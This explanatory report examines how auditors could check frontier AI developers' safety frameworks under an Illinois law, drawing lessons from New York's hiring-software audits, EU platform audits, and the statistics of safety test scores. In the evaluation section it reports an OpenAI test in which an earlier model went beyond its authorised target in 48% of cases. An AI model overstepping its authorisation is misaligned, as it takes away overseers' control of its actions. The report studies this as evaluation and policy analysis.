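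A high grade for a framework doesn't show that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights.

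### Why vagueness pays

Suppose two developers both test their models every 100 days, but one promised to test "regularly" and the other promised to test every 90 days. An auditor would report a deviation only for the second. A precise framework therefore gives a developer more ways to fail, and in Illinois a failure can lead to a penalty.

Anthropic had a mild experience of this. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The longer interval may well have been sensible, but if Anthropic had promised only "timely" evaluations, it would have had no missed deadline to disclose.

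xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, then removed them from the version it published in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them. Developers can also have other reasons to loosen a promise. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, it argued that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the field to less careful ones.

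A commitment can also allow the developer to depart from it. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, its current policy requires it either to keep to that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in its use of these filters. If an auditor applied the current wording to a similar gap, prompt disclosure might count as compliance, even though users would care more about whether the filters were on.

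### Making vagueness costly

Legislators can set minimum content for frameworks, as Illinois, California and the EU have done. OpenAI (2026) published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to address its Californian and European obligations, with sections on risk tiers, safety mitigations, incident response and outside experts. The non-profit METR offers a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice, with sample language and blank sections (METR (2025)). Content rules stop a developer from leaving out a subject, but the developer can still fill a required section with "we take appropriate measures" instead of a tested threshold. A stronger rule would require developers to specify an action, a deadline, a responsible person and the record that staff will keep for each promise. Homewood and colleagues similarly want developers to replace optional wording with conditions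 that trigger a specific action.

Auditors could also give a separate opinion on whether the criteria are adequate, though Illinois doesn't require one. In the example of the 100-day tests, the auditor could report that the first developer complied but that "regularly" was too vague to protect anyone. Auditors would probably disagree more about adequacy than about compliance until someone sets a benchmark for adequacy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to go further than Illinois and set substantive standards for an adequate framework, which could supply that benchmark.

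Published comparisons can embarrass a developer that promises little. Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for "may" than for "will", and lowered several of xAI's scores after its August revision. But a company can raise its grade by writing ambitious promises it doesn't intend to keep. Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers suggest this could be because those companies face less pressure to keep their commitments.

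An audit would catch those broken promises, so the two checks work better together. A developer facing both would do best to make precise promises it could keep. It could still make easy promises, such as testing its models every two years, and that would count against it only in an opinion on adequacy.

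## What happened when earlier laws required audits of algorithms?

Two laws required independent audits of algorithms before Illinois did, and they differ in how specific their criteria are. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, prescribes a formula that every auditor must calculate. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the largest online platforms, sets broad duties and leaves each platform and its auditor to work out much of what those duties involve.

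### New York's formula

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly "bias audit" of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The software might rank CVs or score recorded interviews. An auditor with no financial stake in the employer compares the software's results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish the audit results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

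The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the software moves on to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the most successful group's:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose the software selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The ratio for men is 1, because they have the highest rate.

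When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can mislead an employer that interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing that figure, and the law does not require it to fix the software or stop using it. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. The city adopted that rule's calculation but not its threshold. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

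A fixed formula makes an audit easy to repeat. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to automate the required tests. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. Most of the safety commitments in frontier AI frameworks can't be checked that consistently. But the ratio covers only race and sex, not age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the hiring software picks good candidates, so software that chose applicants at random would usually score close to 1.

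The rules also leave auditors and employers more discretion than the formula suggests. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors still have to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the omission. They may also pool their data with data from other employers using the same product, so a published ratio might mostly describe applicants to those other employers.

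Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers make the ratio unstable. If the highest selection rate is 50% and a group has only ten applicants, selecting one more of them can raise the group's ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. But the exception also means that the smallest minorities may not appear in the report.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University played the role of job seekers and searched for these audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

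| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of other workers, such as warehouse staff.

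The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer whose report they couldn't find might not use such software, might have hidden the report deep in its website, or might have decided the law didn't apply to it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. An employer that bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references needs an audit. Another employer using the same software could avoid one by giving the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. Of the 26 employers that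 replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many products on the market, if not most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

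Employers had a reason to hide bad results, though Wright and colleagues can't prove that they did. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' estimate, while a federal discrimination case could cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 was riskier than publishing nothing. The reports also omitted 20% of impact ratios under the exception for small groups, mostly those for Indigenous people.

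A later search found more audits but no sign that publishing them had become normal. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### An audit of the enforcers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score, so they have little basis for a complaint.

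In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff were not a court, and some of those companies may have had a good defence, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases.

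DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department, much like the students, had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

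The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. The department has since become a tougher regulator in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, describes a more aggressive commissioner with a larger budget and more staff. These changes apply to all of the department's work, so they don't show that enforcement of Local Law 144 has improved.

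### Europe's method

The DSA's audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and 25 needed a yearly audit in 2025. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a legal summary. The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that date. The first DSA audit of ChatGPT should be complete around the end of 2027, just before the Illinois audit duty begins.

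Some of the audited duties are simple, such as giving users a point of contact. The hardest are in Articles 34 and 35. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children or damage to public debate. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These duties resemble a frontier AI framework in that the company assesses its own risks and chooses its own safeguards.

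The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work:

1. The platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. For each duty, the auditor estimates the risk that the platform breaks it, that the platform's controls miss an error, and that the audit misses one too.
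3. The auditor sets criteria based on the platform's benchmarks, along with a materiality threshold.
4. The auditor tests the controls and analyses other evidence of compliance. If it has reasonable doubts, it must also run tests of its own, including tests of algorithms where they are relevant.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it can't reach one with reasonable assurance, it must explain why.
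6. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

A platform that receives criticism must report what it has done in response (*Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The platform must give the auditor access to data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, while the Illinois Act refers only to "materials". The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The report must include the contract between the platform and the auditor, the materiality threshold and the reasons for the size of any sample, so readers can see some of the judgements behind a conclusion.

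The third step gives the platform a lot of influence over the result. Suppose a video site's benchmark is to review 90% of reports about illegal videos within 72 hours, and it manages 93%. An auditor who thinks 72 hours is far too slow can still find that the site complied and put the objection in a comment, a conclusion the regulation calls "positive with comments". The regulation also requires auditors to judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards work, partly by comparing the risks before and after the safeguards were introduced. A stricter auditor could therefore reject a weak benchmark, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for doing so.

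### Different auditors, similar duties

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 and found that auditors mostly checked procedures when assessing the open-ended duties in Articles 34 and 35. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Most conclusions were "positive" or "positive with comments".

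The auditors' handling of one duty shows how cautious they were. A platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on them. KPMG at AliExpress, Deloitte at Booking.com and EY at Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do this. To say that a particular feature should have been assessed, they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

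FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was much less cautious and was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It treated this policy purely as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to consider that the policy might also create risks.

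The Commission was already investigating X over the same duties, but FTI still gave a conclusion on X's risk assessment. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors not to give a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress were also under investigation, and their auditors withheld conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG as the auditor of TikTok.

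X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X's result changed from negative to no conclusion, although no auditor had found that the company had fixed the problems. Albert suggests that X chose BDO because X could expect this outcome. That is plausible but hard to prove, and the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor.

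Auditors also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that in the second round, X received an overall negative opinion because of the number of investigations, even though every conclusion on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments. It also reports that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. X's result is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rules, which require at least one negative conclusion for an overall negative opinion.

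### The second and third rounds

KPMG compared 23 reports from the second round, published in late 2025. The table gives the results for the main risk duties. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider factors such as recommendation algorithms, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
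| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, 87% of conclusions on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment were positive. An auditor can check this duty by asking for the documents. Across all duties, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may also have become more lenient or withheld more of the difficult conclusions.

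The overall audit opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms. Nineteen of the 23 were negative, because a single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with one late notice can therefore get the same opinion as one that fails a quarter of its duties.

Even the detailed figures can be misleading. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any platform in the second, though it had the same auditor both times. The auditor gave one conclusion for each whole article of the DSA, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single negative conclusion could be counted several times.

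Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round of reports in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, when reports were still appearing. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify users' ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running.

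Stripchat, another adult site, had received positive conclusions on every duty in 2025. The two sites may have protected children differently, so the contrast doesn't prove their auditors applied different standards. To judge that, a reader would need to know what each auditor tested, and the reports often don't make that clear. When second-round auditors assessed the protection of children, some tested the platform's controls, some looked directly at the results, and some did both.

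The guidelines on children show that regulators can make a broadly worded duty more specific after audits have started. Auditors will still disagree about some cases, but they can now measure each platform against a common document as well as the platform's own benchmarks.

### What critics and auditors wanted

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* calculated that auditors in the first round found companies compliant with more than 85% of the requirements on average. A high compliance rate is hard to interpret when the platform supplies many of the benchmarks. The article also found that the companies' risk assessments contained little that wasn't already in their published policies. Albert adds that auditors described their methods and evidence so vaguely that researchers struggled to assess them. KPMG, which carries out these audits,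 found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested each duty.

Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm, argued that auditors should not be responsible for defining criteria, including materiality thresholds, samples and tests. It wanted the Commission or an independent body to set common criteria. The firm had an interest in this, since an auditor who applies someone else's threshold is harder to blame for the result. But common criteria would also make the reports easier to compare.

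Others worried about too much standardisation. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface criticised using benchmarks and metrics to measure how likely or severe a risk is. It proposed that platforms and auditors describe risks through standard scenarios instead. For example, every social network might have to consider what would happen if fake accounts spread the wrong election date a week before the vote. Auditors could then compare how platforms had prepared for the same event without reducing the risk to a number.

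No common method has emerged so far. Auditors had completed two full rounds of audits by September 2026, when the paper *Click, Branch, Audit* concluded that methodological frameworks for assessing systemic risks under the DSA were still missing. The paper offers a decision tree for assessing risks to fundamental rights.

### How far the comparison goes

New York's ratio is easy to compare across reports, at least when the underlying data are similar, but it measures only one narrow kind of bias. Europe's broader duties let an auditor criticise a platform's recommendation algorithm or its reasoning about free speech, which no single ratio could capture. But under these broader duties, a positive conclusion from one firm may not mean the same as one from another.

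The laws also differed in ways that have nothing to do with their criteria.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer, in practice | The European Commission |
| How many are covered? | Unknown | 25 services in 2025 |
| What can the auditor see? | Often not the software's inner workings or training data, which the vendor holds | Data, systems, staff and premises |
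| Who enforces it? | A city department that relied on complaints | The Commission, which can open its own investigations |
| How large are the fines? | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

These differences probably explain more of New York's low publication rate than the formula does. Employers could avoid the audit because they decided whether the law covered them, and broader audit criteria wouldn't have changed that. A platform can't escape the DSA by giving its algorithm slightly less weight. By December 2025, only two of the 25 services, Temu and XNXX, had failed to publish a report. A city could keep New York's formula and remove most of the loophole by covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues recommend.

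The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and it has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. These fines don't show that the European audits work, either. The Commission based its decision against X on its own investigation and did not need an auditor's conclusion.

Illinois's law is closer to the European model because a developer can't easily decide that the law doesn't apply to it, but does write many of its own audit criteria. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings could also hire a different firm the following year, as X did.

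## Can a frontier model's test results serve as objective criteria?

A score on a safety test looks like New York's impact ratio, a number that any auditor can recalculate from the same data. Suppose a developer writes 200 tasks to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 25% of them. Its latest model completes 40, or 20%. An auditor can easily confirm that figure, but it is harder to establish that the model is really below the danger threshold, even if the developer is honest and careful and the model doesn't recognise the test.

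### How precise is a pass rate?

The 200 tasks stand in for a much larger number that the developer could have written. Another 200 would have given a slightly different pass rate. The standard error estimates how much the rate would typically vary from one set of tasks to another:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a 20% pass rate on 200 tasks, that is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 14.5% to 25.5%. The 25% threshold lies inside that range, so the model has neither clearly met nor clearly missed it.

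A precise commitment therefore needs a rule for close results. The developer could promise to add safeguards unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 25%. If a model scored 20%, the developer would need to have tested it on at least 246 tasks to avoid adding them. The opposite rule, which requires safeguards only if the whole interval is above 25%, would give the developer an incentive to run a small test. With 50 tasks, a model could score 38% without triggering the safeguards.

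*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The standard error calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set. Staff who write a test for dangerous capabilities usually choose tasks that are easy to think of and mark, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the standard error suggests.

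### Tasks that resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the developer wrote its 200 tasks in groups of five, with each group about the same piece of software. A model that understands the software will tend to pass all five, and one that doesn't will tend to fail them all. This multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

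Here m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises to 4.9 points and the interval widens to 10.4%–29.6%. The 200 tasks are only as informative as 67 independent ones, and the developer would need about 740 tasks to show that a score of 20% was clearly below the threshold.

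This effect varies a lot between tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured it on the company's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was 10% larger. An auditor therefore can't apply the same correction to every test, and needs the result for each task and a list of which tasks belong together.

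Running each task several times reduces the variance of a test score only up to a point, because repeats don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, collecting four answers to each question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A developer that runs 200 tasks five times therefore does not have 1,000 independent results.

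### When the model never fails

The standard error formula doesn't work when a model has a perfect record. If the failure rate p is zero, the standard error is also zero, which would imply complete certainty.

If a model failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 300 refusals in a row in the earlier sampling example are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

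In September 2026, OpenAI published a result of this kind from a test it had built to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance even if OpenAI had run only ten independent trials. But a 0% result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3% after 100 trials, or up to 0.3% after 1,000.

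### Does the test measure the danger?

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing, as the earlier 200-question test on biological weapons might. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews the validity of language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. The review started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Then 29 experts examined those articles.

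| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| The definition was contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Authors chose tasks only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Authors used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Authors used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Authors gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

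These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them examined the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings may not apply to tests that frontier developers write for themselves.

Contested definitions are a particular problem for safety. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. A model that refused every chemistry question would score well on a test that counted only dangerous answers, but a chemistry teacher wouldn't call it a good model.

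Reviews of safety tests have found similar weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined about 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. It also found that 68% relied on the model's answers to single prompts, although someone planning an attack could ask follow-up questions for weeks.

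Researchers can check a test's validity by comparing its results with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should give distinguishable ones. Safety tests often fall short of the second requirement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ranking of models on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. More capable models might be safer in some respects, for instance because they recognise harmful requests better. But a developer could also raise such a score just by making its model more capable.

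The scoring method can also cause problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four tests of AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide whether each was safe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the models in the audit.

The F1 score, a common way to mark tests in which a model labels records safe or unsafe, doesn't count the safe records that the model labels correctly. A program that always answers "unsafe" can therefore score as well as a more accurate model. Suppose 50 of 100 records are unsafe. A model that flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe records labels 70 records correctly. The program that always answers "unsafe" labels only 50 correctly, but both get an F1 score of 0.67.

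AgentHarm, another of the four tests, measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It did better, as its results correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. However, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

An average score can hide the most important result. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into a single figure, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. If a model scored 100% on four tests and 50% on a fifth about weapons, its average would still be 90%. A criterion based on dangerous capabilities should therefore set a separate threshold for each danger.

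### A score belongs to a model and its set-up

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that controls its tools, its memory and how it handles long tasks. Elicitation means finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's full ability. Even a valid test will underestimate a model if elicitation is poor.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It isn't a safety test, but its publisher, ARC Prize, has run the same models in different harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in an adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one. The adapted harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, while the standard one keeps only the notes the model writes.

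The harness can also change which model looks most capable. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. But in the ARC Prize results table, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, Fable 5.2 is behind GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.72% to Astra's 100%.

Other harness settings also affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for that earlier model at six levels of reasoning effort.

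| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If this had been a danger test with a threshold of 50%, a tester using the standard harness at medium effort would have put the model well below the threshold. More effort doesn't always help, since the model scored higher in the standard harness with effort set to "none" than to "low". A better score doesn't necessarily cost more either. At maximum effort, the adapted run scored higher than the standard one but cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

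Outsiders can also find abilities that the official test missed. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) raised this to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The harness made the model write each game's rules as a program, check them against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan. The team also reran games with poor scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. These reruns could only raise the score, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 82-point gap. An auditor who had treated 13% as the limit of the model's ability would have greatly underestimated it.

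OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller improvement for the same model from two settings that retain its reasoning and condense old context. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up keeps comparisons fair.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of a score. A common harness is better for ranking models. To judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold, testers need to know what a determined user could get it to do with any harness. Although a high score proves that a model has the ability, a model may score low only because nobody has yet found the right set-up.

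The number of attempts is part of the set-up too. In a September 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison listed GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results, including 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering "within four attempts". A model that succeeded on 70% of single attempts would reach about the same figure in four tries, if the attempts were independent. The four-attempt figure is more relevant when an attacker can easily retry, and the single-attempt figure when one failure would expose the attacker.

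OpenAI's test of overstepping shows why auditors should also ask which safeguards were running. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% was "without production safeguards", but doesn't repeat that condition for GPT-6 Astra's 0% in the same sentence. An auditor would need to confirm that the conditions matched before crediting the whole improvement to the new model. Results without safeguards are more useful for judging what might happen if someone stole the weights, and results with them for judging the public service.

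### From a score to the chance of a catastrophe

Even a valid, well-elicited score is not a probability of disaster. The extra danger from misuse depends on quantities outside the test:

extra attacks per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

A score of 25% on 200 tasks is not enough to calculate how many more attacks would succeed because of a model. That calculation requires the number of groups that attempt the attack and each group's chance of success with and without the model. For example, if 50 groups a year attempt it and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, there would be 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or an average of one every ten years. The model might also encourage more groups to try.

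Danger may not rise steadily with a model's score either. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's score is its chance of completing each one. Raising the score from 60% to 90% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from 0.6% to 35%. But if the hardest step is obtaining a controlled material, even a perfect score on written tasks might add little to the danger.

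AI developers have no record of how often catastrophes occur at different test scores, so they can't check their risk estimates the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. They have to rely on expert judgement, studies of how people use a model's help, and evidence about smaller incidents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety for policy decisions.

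The choice of test also affects what a threshold means. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one cybersecurity test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. A developer with a 50% threshold would have to add safeguards if it used ExploitBench but not if it used ExploitGym. Both scores may be accurate, because the tests may differ in difficulty and in the skills they require. If a regulator set the same percentage for all tests, it would correspond to a different level of danger on each.

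An auditor can still check whether the developer chose its threshold before seeing the score, wrote down the assumptions that connect the threshold to real harm, and consulted people who understand the attack. The auditor can also ask what result would have changed the developer's mind. But how much risk the public should accept is a policy question that neither auditing nor testing can settle.

### How quickly tests wear out

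A threshold that developers set carefully can become useless within months. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best frontier model scored 0.51% when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no progress by May.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
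| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In one harness, scores rose very fast, from 7.78% in July to 62.7%. September's 99.9% came from a different harness, so comparing it with July's score would exaggerate the models' progress. An Illinois developer must review its framework at least once a year, so a similar test of dangerous abilities could go from far too hard to far too easy between two reviews.

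A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. A saturated danger test can still show that a model has crossed the threshold, but not how far beyond it the model is or whether the next model is worse. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected random error:

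saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means random error could easily explain the gap. The study classified 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers measured error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions was treated as if it had 20. If the best model scored 95% on such a test and the fifth-best 92%, the index would be 0.86 (high), compared with 0.05 (low) using all 400 questions. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

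Keeping test questions secret made no clear difference in the study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller error. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

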